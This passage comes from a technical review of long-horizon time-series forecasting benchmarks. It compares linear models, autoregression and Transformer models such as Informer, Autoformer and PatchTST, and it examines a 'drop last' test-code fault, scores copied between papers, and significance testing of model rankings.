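The last weight in each row makes the row sum to 1. Toner and Darlow prove that NLinear can express every linear model whose rows sum to 1, and no others. A linear layer with RevIN has the same constraint, but RevIN multiplies the layer's constant by the standard deviation of the input window.

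The training error of a linear regression is a convex function of its weights, so it has a single minimum (if the data are varied enough), which a standard formula finds without gradient descent. Linear and DLinear share this minimum, so DLinear's trend split can affect the result only by changing the path that training takes. The large gap that Zeng and colleagues first found on ETTm2 when they removed the split must therefore have come from incomplete training. When Toner and Darlow trained both models, the scores at 720 steps were 0.356 with the split and 0.362 without it.

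They also compared the exact least-squares solution with gradient-trained models on eight of the nine datasets, leaving out ILI. By their count, least squares was better in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon. The table gives the MSE at 720 steps. "Normalised" means that RevIN was applied to each window without the learned α and β.

| Dataset | Least squares | DLinear, trained | Least squares, normalised | NLinear, trained |
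|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.491 | 0.522 | 0.460 | 0.464 |
| ETTh2 | 0.900 | 0.664 | 0.380 | 0.406 |
| ETTm1 | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.415 | 0.424 |
| ETTm2 | 0.415 | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.355 |
| Electricity | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Traffic | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.448 | 0.451 |
| Weather | 0.304 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| Exchange-Rate | 1.392 | 0.929 | 0.992 | 1.035 |

Normalised least squares has a lower error than NLinear in all 32 combinations, but only by about 2 per cent on average. Exact fitting makes the baseline slightly stronger and much easier to reproduce, because the result doesn't depend on a learning rate or a random start.

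The constraint on the rows matters far more than the fitting method. Without it, least squares does worse than the trained DLinear at every horizon on ETTh2, ETTm2 and Exchange-Rate. Early stopping probably protects DLinear when the level changes later, because training ends before the weights fit the training period exactly. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, unconstrained least squares does clearly worse than Autoformer's published 0.515, while the normalised version beats it. On Exchange-Rate at that horizon, every model in the table does worse than Repeat, which scored 0.823 in 2022.

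### Why one layer can continue a periodic series

In *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2023) attribute the linear models' success to cycles in the data. If a series repeats every p steps and the input window covers at least p steps, a linear layer can forecast it without error by copying an earlier cycle, as the seasonal naive forecast does.

This is one of many solutions. With a sine wave of period 30 and a window of 90, the layer can copy from one, two or three cycles back, or mix the three in any proportions that sum to 1. In noisy data, mixing cycles can reduce the expected error. Suppose each hourly reading is a fixed daily pattern plus independent noise with variance σ². Copying yesterday's reading gives an expected squared error of 2σ², because both the copied value and the future one contain noise. Averaging k days gives σ²(1 + 1/k), which is 1.25σ²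 with a 96-hour window and 1.07σ² with 336 hours. A linear layer can learn this average from the data, so it can do much better than the seasonal naive forecast on a stable cycle. It also gains from a longer window.

An input window that covers a full period is sufficient but not always necessary. A pure sine wave with angular frequency ω satisfies x(t) = 2cos(ω) x(t−1) − x(t−2), so two past values determine the rest. *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting* develops this view. The characteristic roots of such an equation determine whether its solutions grow, die out or oscillate. When there is no noise, they also govern the long-run behaviour of a linear forecast.

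Li and colleagues found that a linear layer has difficulty with trends and with channels that have different periods.

Copying the last cycle ignores any upward trend since then, and they prove that the error of such a forecast j steps ahead is at most K(p + j), where p is the cycle length and K is the trend's steepest slope. With a daily cycle and a rise of 0.01 an hour, this allows an error of up to 7.44 after 720 hours. Trained linear layers also fitted trends badly in their simulations, although a linear formula, x(t) = 2x(t−p) − x(t−2p), can continue a cycle on a straight line exactly. RevIN solved the problem in their tests. After normalisation, every stretch of a straight line looks the same, so the layer has only one pattern to learn.

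A linear layer is harder to fit when channels with different periods share its weights. Li and colleagues prove that an exact solution exists if the window covers the least common multiple of all the periods, which is 600 hours for periods of 24 and 25 hours. On simulated sine waves, the shared layer handled two channels but got worse as they added channels with other periods, while a separate layer for each channel still worked. On real data with a 336-step window, separate layers lowered the MSE of RLinear, a linear layer with RevIN, from 0.175 to 0.146 on Weather at 96 steps and from 0.140 to 0.134 on Electricity. Differing periods may not fully explain the gain on Weather, because its channels also measure different physical quantities.

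A linear layer should also forecast poorly when the length of a cycle changes, because its weights are fixed after training. If the layer copies readings from whole days earlier and a 24-hour cycle lengthens to 25 hours, the forecast is one hour out of step on the first day and twelve hours out on the twelfth, when it predicts troughs where there are peaks. The same applies to any other change in how the future depends on the past. A model that estimated the period from each window could adapt. Li and colleagues did not test this case, and they note that the usual benchmarks have stable seasonal patterns.

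They also took four nonlinear networks, including PatchTST, and froze everything before the final linear layer at its random initial weights. The table gives the MSE with a window and a horizon of 336 steps.

| Dataset | RLinear | PatchTST | PatchTST, frozen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| ETTh2 | 0.325 | 0.331 | 0.328 |
| ETTm1 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.371 |
| ETTm2 | 0.273 | 0.276 | 0.280 |

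Training PatchTST's attention layers made almost no difference. Across the four networks, the version with frozen attention layers had the lower error in 12 of 16 comparisons. The final linear layer evidently accounted for most of the forecasting accuracy on the ETT data. This conclusion can't be extended to all datasets, because PatchTST beat RLinear at every horizon on Weather and Electricity.

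### Autoregression with 512 past values

Autoregression predates the dispute, and the 2021 papers included a version of it, ARIMA, which did badly. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, attribute this to the usual software. Automatic ARIMA programs typically consider only about five past values, which on 15-minute data cover 75 minutes, far too short to contain a daily cycle. The researchers instead fitted a plain autoregression on 512 past values, using a graphics processor for speed.

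The model has 513 parameters, with one weight for each of 512 past values and a constant. It predicts one step at a time, so it reaches step 720 by repeatedly feeding its predictions back in as inputs. This makes it equivalent to a linear layer with heavily constrained weights. For example, with two past values and weights φ₁ and φ₂, the first prediction is φ₁y(t) + φ₂y(t−1), and the second is (φ₁² + φ₂)y(t) + φ₁φ₂y(t−1), so two numbers determine all four weights. A direct linear layer from 512 past steps to 720 future steps has 368,640 weights to estimate.

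Saqur and colleagues compare these scores with those of Informer, Autoformer and many later models on the four ETT datasets. The table shows part of their comparison, in MSE. TimeMixer++ is a 2025 successor to TimeMixer.

| Dataset | T | Informer | Autoformer | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer++ | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.865 | 0.449 | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.386 | 0.361 | 0.358 |
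| | 192 | 1.008 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.416 | 0.390 |
| | 336 | 1.107 | 0.521 | 0.439 | 0.546 | 0.487 | 0.430 | 0.410 |
| | 720 | 1.181 | 0.514 | 0.472 | 0.544 | 0.503 | 0.467 | 0.424 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 3.755 | 0.346 | 0.289 | 0.308 | 0.297 | 0.276 | 0.271 |
| | 720 | 3.647 | 0.515 | 0.605 | 0.436 | 0.427 | 0.392 | 0.395 |
| ETTm1 | 96 | – | 0.505 | 0.299 | 0.352 | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.299 |
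| | 720 | – | 0.671 | 0.425 | 0.462 | 0.491 | 0.440 | 0.426 |
| ETTm2 | 96 | – | 0.255 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.163 |
| | 720 | – | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.373 | 0.366 |

Autoregression beats Autoformer in all 16 combinations of dataset and horizon, by 27 per cent on average. It also beats Informer wherever Informer has a score, with less than half the error. It clearly beats DLinear on three datasets and roughly ties with it on ETTm1.

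Saqur and colleagues copied most of these rows from earlier papers, taking the specialised Transformers' scores from the TimeMixer++ paper and the pretrained models' scores from Xu, Gupta and colleagues. The autoregression row also matches the results of Xu, Gupta and colleagues in all 16 places. The models therefore had different input windows, with 512 steps for autoregression, 336 for the DLinear row above and 96 for Autoformer. The TimeMixer++ paper's DLinear score on ETTh1 at a horizon of 96 steps is 0.397, close to the 0.400 that Zeng and colleagues measured for plain Linear with a 96-step window, which suggests that the paper's other models had short windows too.

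PatchTST's results depend on the window. It loses to autoregression in all 16 combinations when the copied scores are used. It wins 6 of them, including all four on ETTm1, with the scores Li and colleagues obtained from a 336-step window, such as 0.381 instead of 0.460 on ETTh1 at 96 steps. The table is therefore fair evidence that autoregression is a strong baseline on ETT, but it exaggerates autoregression's lead over the later Transformers.

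The Autoformer row contains small discrepancies. On ETTh2 at 96 steps, the new table gives Autoformer 0.346 and FEDformer 0.358, the reverse of Zeng and colleagues' figures, so the two scores were evidently swapped at some point in copying. On ETTm2 at 720 steps, the row has the 0.433 from the 2022 comparison instead of Wu and colleagues' original 0.422. Wu and colleagues also reported slightly lower errors at 336 steps on the hourly datasets, with 0.505 on ETTh1 and 0.471 on ETTh2, compared with 0.521 and 0.482 in the new table. None of these differences brings Autoformer near autoregression. FEDformer's row differs more, with errors on ETTh1 5 to 18 per cent higher than in 2022.

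These results also weaken Zeng and colleagues' explanation that the earlier statistical baselines did poorly because they forecast iteratively. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, automatic ARIMA scored 0.738 and the long autoregression 0.424, although both forecast one step at a time. DLinear, which forecasts all steps directly, scored 0.472. On these data, the old baselines' short memory reduced their accuracy more than iteration did. Even automatic ARIMA beat Autoformer at all four horizons on ETTh2, scoring 0.324 against 0.358 at the shortest.

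Having few parameters probably helps most when data are scarce. On ETTh1, autoregression has 5 to 8 per cent less error than Toner and Darlow's normalised least squares. On ETTm1, which has four times as many readings, autoregression is slightly better at 96 steps, the two tie at 192, and least squares is slightly better at 336 and 720.

### Tuned regression against newer models

ETT is the benchmark most favorable to linear models. In a wider comparison, Xu, Gupta and colleagues added Weather, Electricity and Traffic and used a standard information criterion to choose the number of past values. The average root mean squared error over the seven datasets was 0.551 for autoregression, 0.567 for DLinear and 0.538 for TTM, the best pretrained model, which uses mixing layers instead of attention. Autoregression was therefore competitive with models trained on millions of other series, but it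 did not beat all of them.

In *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) tuned a linear model more thoroughly. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and searched over window length, normalisation, penalty and data augmentation. The tuned model beat Transformers, multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks on six of eight benchmarks.

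The search also showed why a single recipe had worked badly for linear models. As the horizon T increased, the best window grew roughly in proportion to T^0.46 on ETTm2 but shrank in proportion to T^−0.19 on Exchange-Rate and Traffic. Lengthening the horizon from 96 to 720 steps therefore multiplies the best window by about 2.5 on ETTm2 and by about 0.7 on the other two. Almost every series did best when the model normalised by the most recent part of the window, a compromise between RevIN, which uses the whole window, and NLinear, which uses only the last value.

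On Exchange-Rate, the extensive search led to a listed MSE of 0.081, apparently for the 96-step horizon. Repeat, which has no settings, has the same MSE at that horizon.

*Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, extends the dispute to benchmarks for pretrained models, such as GIFT-Eval, which usually include a seasonal naive forecast or DLinear as the simple baseline. According to the paper, a carefully tuned linear regression outperforms many deep learning methods, including iTransformer, as well as Chronos Base, a widely used pretrained Transformer. The paper proposes using linear regression to test the benchmarks themselves, because if a new model can't beat it, the benchmark may not show what the model has learned. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* reports a similar result for a linear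 model that first compresses its input by principal component analysis. That comparison is less even, because the linear part is trained on each target dataset, while zero-shot models forecast data they were not trained on.

### Weak models or easy data

Linear regression can score well because its rivals are poor, or because the data contain little that it can't capture. Defenders of larger models can reasonably argue the second. Saqur and colleagues themselves attribute the linear models' success largely to the strong cycles in the standard datasets, and the litmus-test paper calls for more nonlinear data.

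Theory supports this reply in an extreme case. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) analyzes a simplified form of attention, without the softmax, on data generated by an autoregression. Even with the best possible parameters, such a model can't have a lower expected squared error than classical linear predictors. If a benchmark were close to an autoregression, attention could at best tie with linear regression, and the tie would not show how the two compare on harder data.

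Toner and Darlow suggest, however, that a linear model may be too simple for the larger standard datasets, Electricity, Traffic and Weather, because least squares did very well on them even without a penalty to prevent overfitting. PatchTST's lead over DLinear on the same three datasets supports this view, as does DLinear's failure on simulated chaotic systems.

Easy data can explain why a good nonlinear model only ties with a linear one, but not why Informer and Autoformer did worse. A network that has learned a simple pattern should forecast it about as well as a regression does, yet on ETTh1 Autoformer's error was at least a fifth higher than that of a model with 513 parameters. Easy data is therefore a reason not to draw too broad a conclusion about attention in general, but it makes the two 2021 models look weaker, since they failed to learn patterns that a regression could.

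## 2024 to 2026: software faults, copied scores and missing significance tests

All these comparisons rely on published test scores. From 2024, researchers reported a fault in test code that many later projects had inherited from Informer. They also criticised the practices of copying old scores into new tables and ranking models without checking whether chance could explain the differences. These problems matter most when models have similar scores, as the newer ones do.

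### The "drop last" fault

Test code runs a model on batches of windows to save time. The windows rarely fill a whole number of batches, so the last batch is usually incomplete. Informer's code turns on the "drop last" option for testing, which discards that batch. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, trace the fault to this code, and *SparseTSF* (2024), which introduced a linear model with about a thousand parameters, also dates it to Informer.

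The test part of ETTh1 has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,785 windows at a horizon of 96. Batches of 32 leave out one window, while batches of 512 leave out 225, or 8 per cent of the total. The windows are in time order, so the missing windows always come from the end of the test period. Two models with different batch sizes are therefore tested on slightly different periods.

The option to discard an incomplete last batch had a purpose, because, as *XCTFormer* (2026) explains, averaging batch scores without regard to batch size gives a small last batch too much weight. With 2,785 windows in batches of 32, the single leftover window would form the 88th batch and count as much as 32 ordinary windows. Weighting each batch by its size also avoids this problem and keeps all the data.

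*TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on ETTh2. The number of missing windows is for a horizon of 336 steps, and the scores are MSE.

| Batch size | Windows discarded, of 2,545 | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

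With batches of 512, PatchTST's measured error is 17 per cent lower than its true value, although the model is the same. FEDformer is the most accurate of the three when every window is counted, but PatchTST ranks above it at a batch size of 64.

The end of the ETTh2 test period appears unusually hard to forecast. PatchTST's average MSE is 0.420 over all 2,545 windows and 0.375 without the last 113, so its MSE on those 113 must be about 1.40. The same calculation gives 1.21 for DLinear and 0.84 for FEDformer, so discarding the last windows helped PatchTST most.

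### Whether the fault affected Informer and Autoformer

Informer's published code had the fault. Ait Yahia and colleagues did not check Autoformer's code, but it probably had the fault too, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge the Informer repository as a source.

For most datasets, the effect on these two models must have been small. Wu and colleagues trained Autoformer in batches of 32. If they also tested in batches of 32, they lost one ETTh1 window at horizons of 96 and 192, and 17 windows at 336 and 720. At 720 steps, Autoformer's MSE is 0.514 and NLinear's is 0.440. For the 17 missing windows (out of 2,161) to erase NLinear's lead, its MSE on them would have to exceed Autoformer's by more than 9, which is about twenty times NLinear's average error.

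ILI is the exception, because its test set has only 193 weeks. At a horizon of 36 weeks there are 158 windows, and batches of 32 leave out 30 of them, or 19 per cent. The fault could therefore have changed ILI scores noticeably. But two models that used the same batch size lost the same windows, so comparing them is still fair for the shorter period.

The fault matters more for later models, whose scores often differ by a few per cent. Qiu and colleagues name FEDformer and PatchTST among the models whose code used the option. In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues examined the current test code of a selection of small forecasting models. By then, the repositories for DLinear, SparseTSF and *FITS* (2023), a small linear model that works on frequencies, kept the last batch. The FITS repository was one of the first places to document the fault. The repositories for FreTS, Amplifier, PITS,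 TimeKAN and xPatch still discarded the batch by default. The xPatch developers do this deliberately to match older published baselines, and report corrected results separately. RLinear's code, last updated in 2023, also has the fault. S-Mamba's code turns the option on but tests one window at a time, so it discards nothing.

SparseTSF repeated its comparison without the fault, taking most of the corrected baseline scores from the FITS repository, and its conclusions held. The model's own error may have risen slightly. With 720 past steps, its average MSE was 0.394 on ETTh1 and 0.405 on Traffic in tables made before the correction, and 0.406 and 0.413 in a later comparison whose published code keeps every window. These increases of 2 to 3 per cent may also reflect other differences between the runs.

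Other researchers avoided the problem in their own experiments. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) turned the option off, and *K²VAE* (2025) did so for all its baselines. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) set the batch size on ETTh1 to 2,161, the number of test windows at a horizon of 720, so that one batch held the whole test set. These choices don't correct scores copied from older papers.

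### An Informer score from 2021 in later papers

Running a dozen baselines on nine datasets takes a lot of computing, so researchers often copy scores from earlier papers. In 2021, Wu and colleagues reported an MSE of 0.777 for Informer on Traffic at 336 steps. Zeng and colleagues listed the same 0.777 in 2022, with 0.719, 0.696 and 0.864 at the other three horizons. These four scores average 0.764, the same average that the iTransformer paper gave for Informer on Traffic in 2023, so its baseline evidently came from the 2021 run.

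Error on Traffic fell by 13 per cent when Liu and colleagues applied Informer's attention across channels, but they apparently measured the fall against a run from two years earlier. The figure therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two runs.

Copying scores also copies mistakes. For example, a slightly wrong Autoformer score on ETTm2 appears in both the 2022 comparison and the 2026 table by Saqur and colleagues. *XCTFormer*, like Saqur and colleagues, takes baseline results from the TimeMixer++ paper, so an error in its table could reappear in several comparisons that appear independent.

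A more common problem is that a copied score was measured with a different look-back window from the scores it is compared with. According to figures that Ait Yahia and colleagues collected, SparseTSF's average MSE on Traffic is 0.635 with 96 past steps and 0.405 with 720. Copying the first number into a table of models with long windows would overstate SparseTSF's error by more than half. The same change in window lowers the error of CycleNet, another small model, from 0.486 to 0.406 on the same data. Ait Yahia and colleagues note that the window often matters more than the choice between competing models.

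Repeat's scores are safer to copy, because the method has no settings and needs only the last value. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024), a critique of FITS, includes a table with Repeat's 2022 scores on Weather. Those scores are still valid if the test windows and scaling are the same. The DLinear scores beside them come from a 336-step input window, while FITS used 700 steps on Weather. FITS's lead over PatchTST in that table is 2 to 4 per cent, small enough for such differences in input length to matter.

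Copied scores made Informer look worse on ETTh2 but better on ETTh1 at 720 steps, where the copied error was less than half of what Zeng and colleagues measured in their own shuffling test.

Informer and Autoformer, both from 2021, still appeared in results tables long after stronger baselines were available. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a language model to forecasting, includes them among its baselines. Neither ranks first in any of its long-horizon comparisons, so beating them is weak evidence for a new model.

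Published model sizes are unreliable too. For FITS on Electricity with 720 past steps, Ait Yahia and colleagues found three papers that reported 462, about 10,500 and 133,600 parameters. The largest figure is 289 times the smallest, and differences in forecast horizon account for less than a factor of two of that gap. Some papers may have counted each complex number as one parameter and others as two, or used different frequency limits, but they don't report these choices. DLinear's published counts, by contrast, match its code exactly.

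### A benchmark without a clear winner

If models differ by only a few per cent, even correct scores may not show which is better. Brigato and colleagues tested this in February 2025 with DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer, a Transformer designed to use external variables. Their 14 datasets were seven of the nine standard ones (all except Traffic and ILI) and seven larger ones that include brain recordings, air quality, rainfall and pedestrian counts.

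They ran 40 tuning trials for each model and dataset, varying the window length from 96 to 720 steps, the learning rate, the number of layers and the size of the internal vectors. TimeMixer had a narrower range for the last two because it needed too much memory. They then trained each tuned model three times, from different random starts, at each of the four usual horizons. That makes 2,800 tuning runs and 840 final runs, in line with their total of more than 3,500 networks. They repeated the whole search on some datasets, and the results were mostly stable.

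The winner depended on how the results were summarised. By average MSE, iTransformer was first with 0.570, followed by TimeXer (0.712), PatchTST (0.738) and DLinear (0.797). Almost all of iTransformer's lead came from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which it had less than half the error of any other model. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.483, 0.486, 0.505 and 0.505. TimeXer comes first if MotorImagery is left out and each model is scored by the best of its three runs instead of their mean.

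TimeMixer's average MSE was 2,408 because of one result. On Exchange-Rate at 336 steps, its MSE averaged 134,815 over three runs, although its best run scored 1.58. A single failed training run can therefore determine a ranking based on averages.

Ranks are less sensitive to such extremes. For each dataset, the model with the lowest MSE gets rank 1 and the one with the highest gets rank 5. The table shows average ranks calculated from the published scores, first for all datasets and then with one left out.

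| Dataset left out | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| BeijingAir | 3.23 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Weather | 3.08 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| Exchange-Rate | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 3.08 |
| PedestrianCounts | 3.15 | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 2.77 |

With all 14 datasets, three models tie for first, but leaving out one dataset can put any of the four larger models first. Dropping the 720-step forecasts also changes the ranking. TimeXer then leads with an average rank of about 2.6, and iTransformer falls from joint first to last, at about 3.3.

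The full results contain two misprints. The row for Electricity at 192 steps repeats the one for Weather, and TimeMixer's average on Electricity repeats its average on ETTm2. A separate table gives the Electricity average as 0.156, which is consistent with the published ranks.

The benchmark does not include a naive forecast such as Repeat, and this matters on Exchange-Rate. Repeat's published MSEs there are 0.081, 0.167 and 0.305 at the first three horizons, while the lowest among the five tuned models are 0.093, 0.180 and 0.885. At 720 steps, only DLinear (0.568) beat Repeat (0.823). The comparison is rough because the data preparation may differ. On ETTm2, for example, DLinear scored 0.108 at 96 steps, far below the usual 0.167.

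Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to eight models and about 5,000 networks on 14 datasets in the journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They again concluded that small changes to the set-up or the error measure greatly alter which models appear to advance the field.

### The Friedman test and the sign test

Brigato and colleagues built a model called iPatch to show how easily a new model can appear to outperform others. It combines iTransformer's attention across channels with PatchTST's attention across segments of time. iPatch had the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, and the second-best average MSE, results that a typical paper might have presented as an advance.

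They then applied the Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. For N datasets, k models and an average rank Rⱼ for each model, the statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] Σⱼ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)².

If the models are equally good, each average rank should be close to (k + 1)/2, which is 3.5 for six models. The observed average ranks were 3.71 for DLinear, 3.50 for PatchTST, 3.71 for iTransformer, 3.57 for TimeMixer, 3.43 for TimeXer and 3.07 for iPatch. Their squared distances from 3.5 add up to 0.283. Multiplying this sum by 12N/(k(k + 1)), which is 4 for N = 14 and k = 6, gives a χ² of about 1.13, or 1.14 with unrounded ranks.

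The p-value was 0.95, so equally good models would produce differences at least this large 95 per cent of the time. Significance at the usual 5 per cent level would require a χ² of about 11.1, and the maximum, if the models ranked in the same order on every dataset, is 70. For the original five models, without iPatch, the published ranks give a p-value of about 0.99.

The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each has the lower error. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win on any dataset. DLinear won on six of the 14 datasets against each of PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer, and on seven against each of TimeXer and iPatch. None of these results is distinguishable from chance.

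Brigato and colleagues found only one significant difference, between iPatch and iTransformer, where iPatch won on 11 datasets. They report p = 0.05. The exact probability of at least 11 wins in 14 tosses is

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1)/2¹⁴ = 0.029,

and counting equally lopsided results in either direction doubles it to 0.057, just above the threshold. Six models also form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, one would expect 15 × 0.057, or about 0.9, results this extreme by chance. The comparison with iTransformer was a natural one to make, since iPatch is a modified version of it, but the evidence that the change helped is weak.

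A non-significant result doesn't show that the models are equally good. With 14 datasets, the two-sided sign test requires at least 12 wins for significance. A model that truly had the lower error on 70 per cent of all possible datasets would reach that number only 16 per cent of the time. The test also ignores the size of each win, so a lead of 0.1 per cent on Electricity counts as much as iTransformer's large lead on MotorImagery. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish a general winner among these models, though one of them may still be better for a particular kind of series.

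The 2025 benchmark didn't include Informer or Autoformer, so its result can't be extended to them, but the same test can be applied to their published scores. In the 2022 comparison, NLinear had a lower MSE than both on all nine datasets, at every horizon. Nine wins out of nine give a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁹, or 0.004.

This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the four ETT datasets come from two electricity transformers, each recorded at two intervals. Counting each transformer once leaves seven datasets and a p-value of 0.016. Treating all the ETT data as a single source leaves six and a p-value of 0.03, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. Repeat beat Informer on four datasets and lost on five, so the sign test shows no significant difference between them overall, although Informer's errors on ETTh2 and Exchange-Rate were several times as large as Repeat's at most horizons.

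## 2024 to 2026: whether the nine datasets and their error measures can settle the question

Winning on all nine datasets shows little about forecasting in general if the datasets are unlike most other time series, as Saqur and colleagues argue they are. Most of them have strong, regular cycles that a linear or statistical model can capture, so small gains on them are poor evidence of progress. Saqur and colleagues call for data with structural breaks (lasting changes in how a series behaves), changing volatility and drifting relationships between variables. They also want every paper to include simple baselines.

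### How periodic the datasets are

Their main evidence is autocorrelation plots for all seven channels of each ETT dataset, each marked with the lag of its main peak. They describe a persistent daily cycle, but the marked peaks are less uniform than they describe. The table counts the channels whose main peak falls within three hours of a one-day lag.

| Dataset | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
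| ETTh1 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| ETTh2 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| ETTm1 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| ETTm2 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

That makes 29 of 56 plots. In 11 others the peak is at a delay of 11 to 13 hours, and a half-day cycle also repeats daily. The remaining 16 have peaks at other delays, such as 15 hours or 90 minutes, or no marked peak. These channels may still have a weaker daily cycle, but the plots don't establish one.

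The Weather dataset is also mixed. Temperature, humidity and sunlight peak at delays of 23 to 24 hours. Wind speed has no stable cycle, since it peaks at 40 minutes in the training data and 17 hours in the test data. ILI has a clear yearly cycle. Exchange-Rate is close to a random walk and has no cycle. The periodicity argument therefore holds for most of the benchmark.

The datasets are also few and closely related. Five of the nine record electricity use or equipment, and four of those five come from the same two transformers. Saqur and colleagues' own table of scores covers only these four. ILI has just 966 weekly values, and its 193-week test set covers fewer than four influenza seasons, so one unusual winter can change the result considerably. *PAX-TS* (2025), a study of forecast explanation, found no model considerably better than the naive forecast on Exchange-Rate, influenza or Covid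 data, although the best models significantly beat it across all the datasets tested.

One of Saqur and colleagues' objections rests on a mistake about the Weather dataset. Weather is recorded every ten minutes, so a 720-step forecast covers five days. Saqur and colleagues treat such forecasts as covering 30 days or more, and object that even GraphCast, a leading weather model, is reliable for only 10 to 12 days. The objection would apply to the American weather records in the Informer paper, which are hourly, so 720 steps cover 30 days, but later papers replaced those records.

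### The case for seasonal data

Many forecasters work with series that have daily, weekly or yearly cycles, such as electricity use, road traffic and temperature, and a benchmark without such cycles would represent these fields badly. Periodic data should also suit Autoformer, whose central operation searches for cycles. It is therefore hard to blame the choice of data for Autoformer doing worse than linear models on Electricity and Traffic.

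The objection applies more strongly to general claims about attention or linear models, because good results on regular cycles don't show how a model will perform when the cycle breaks down. NeurIPS rejected Saqur and colleagues' paper from its 2025 position paper track, although two of the three reviewers favoured acceptance. One of those two noted that classical methods have limits when there are many series or rich outside information. The third asked whether the paper sufficiently discussed settings where Transformers might have an advantage.

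### Tests on other data

In *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the clearest claim in favour of the 2021 models. Their benchmark, BasicTS+, covers more than 45 models and 20 datasets and trains every model with the same program. They sort the datasets by whether they have stable patterns, a drifting distribution or no clear pattern, and report that the linear models of 2022 beat Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer only on data without stable patterns.

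This conflicts with the 2022 comparison, where NLinear had lower errors than all three on Electricity and Traffic. Retraining might explain part of the difference. The 2022 comparison copied its scores for Informer and Autoformer from earlier results, and when Shao and colleagues reran two older traffic models, they got errors up to 33 per cent lower than the published ones. Some tasks in the benchmark also forecast only 12 steps from the previous 12, which is too little history for a linear layer to capture a daily cycle.

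Using the TFB benchmark, Qiu and colleagues found that linear models did better on data with strong trends or shifts. TFB covers more fields than most earlier benchmarks and adds statistical and machine-learning methods, according to *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026). Results from both benchmarks suggest that the type of data affects which kind of model wins, but these conclusions are about groups of models and don't show that Informer or Autoformer individually beats a well-tuned linear model.

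The UrbanAI 2025 Challenge provides a direct comparison on new data. Entrants had to forecast a building's indoor temperature from data such as the weather and thermostat settings, without using past temperatures. Gokhman (2025), in *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge*, gave six models 96 steps of this data and used a forecast horizon of 96 steps.

| Model | Training MSE | Validation MSE | Test MSE | Test MAE |
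|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLinear | 0.062 | 0.467 | 0.522 | 0.246 |
| DLinear | 0.066 | 0.474 | 0.549 | 0.281 |
| Linear | 0.068 | 0.488 | 0.563 | 0.286 |
| Autoformer | 0.084 | 0.620 | 0.737 | 0.360 |
| Transformer | 0.033 | 0.530 | 1.437 | 0.834 |
| Informer | – | – | 1.437 | 0.834 |

Autoformer's MSE is 41 per cent higher than NLinear's on the test data and 33 per cent higher on the validation data. The ordinary Transformer fits the training data best but does worst on the test data, which is a typical sign of overfitting.

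Informer's score is unreliable. It matches the Transformer's to four decimal places on both measures, which is very unlikely for two different networks, so one row may be a copy of the other. Gokhman also gives no training or validation score for Informer.

The rest of the table also needs caution. Gokhman reports one score per model, without error ranges, and technical problems limited the test to part of the official data. NLinear normally adds the last value of the forecast series back to its output, but this test did not let models use past temperatures, and the paper doesn't explain what NLinear added instead.

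On ETTm2, Krupakar and Kandappan report much lower errors for Informer than the 2021 papers did. At 720 steps its MSE is 0.360, compared with 3.379 in Wu and colleagues' table. Informer's errors fell the most, but the other models' errors are also lower than usual, so the data preparation probably differed. NLinear still has a lower MSE than Informer and Autoformer at all four horizons. The gap is smallest at 720 steps, where NLinear's MSE is 0.211 and Autoformer's is 0.228. Autoformer's MAE is slightly lower at that horizon (0.340 against 0.346).

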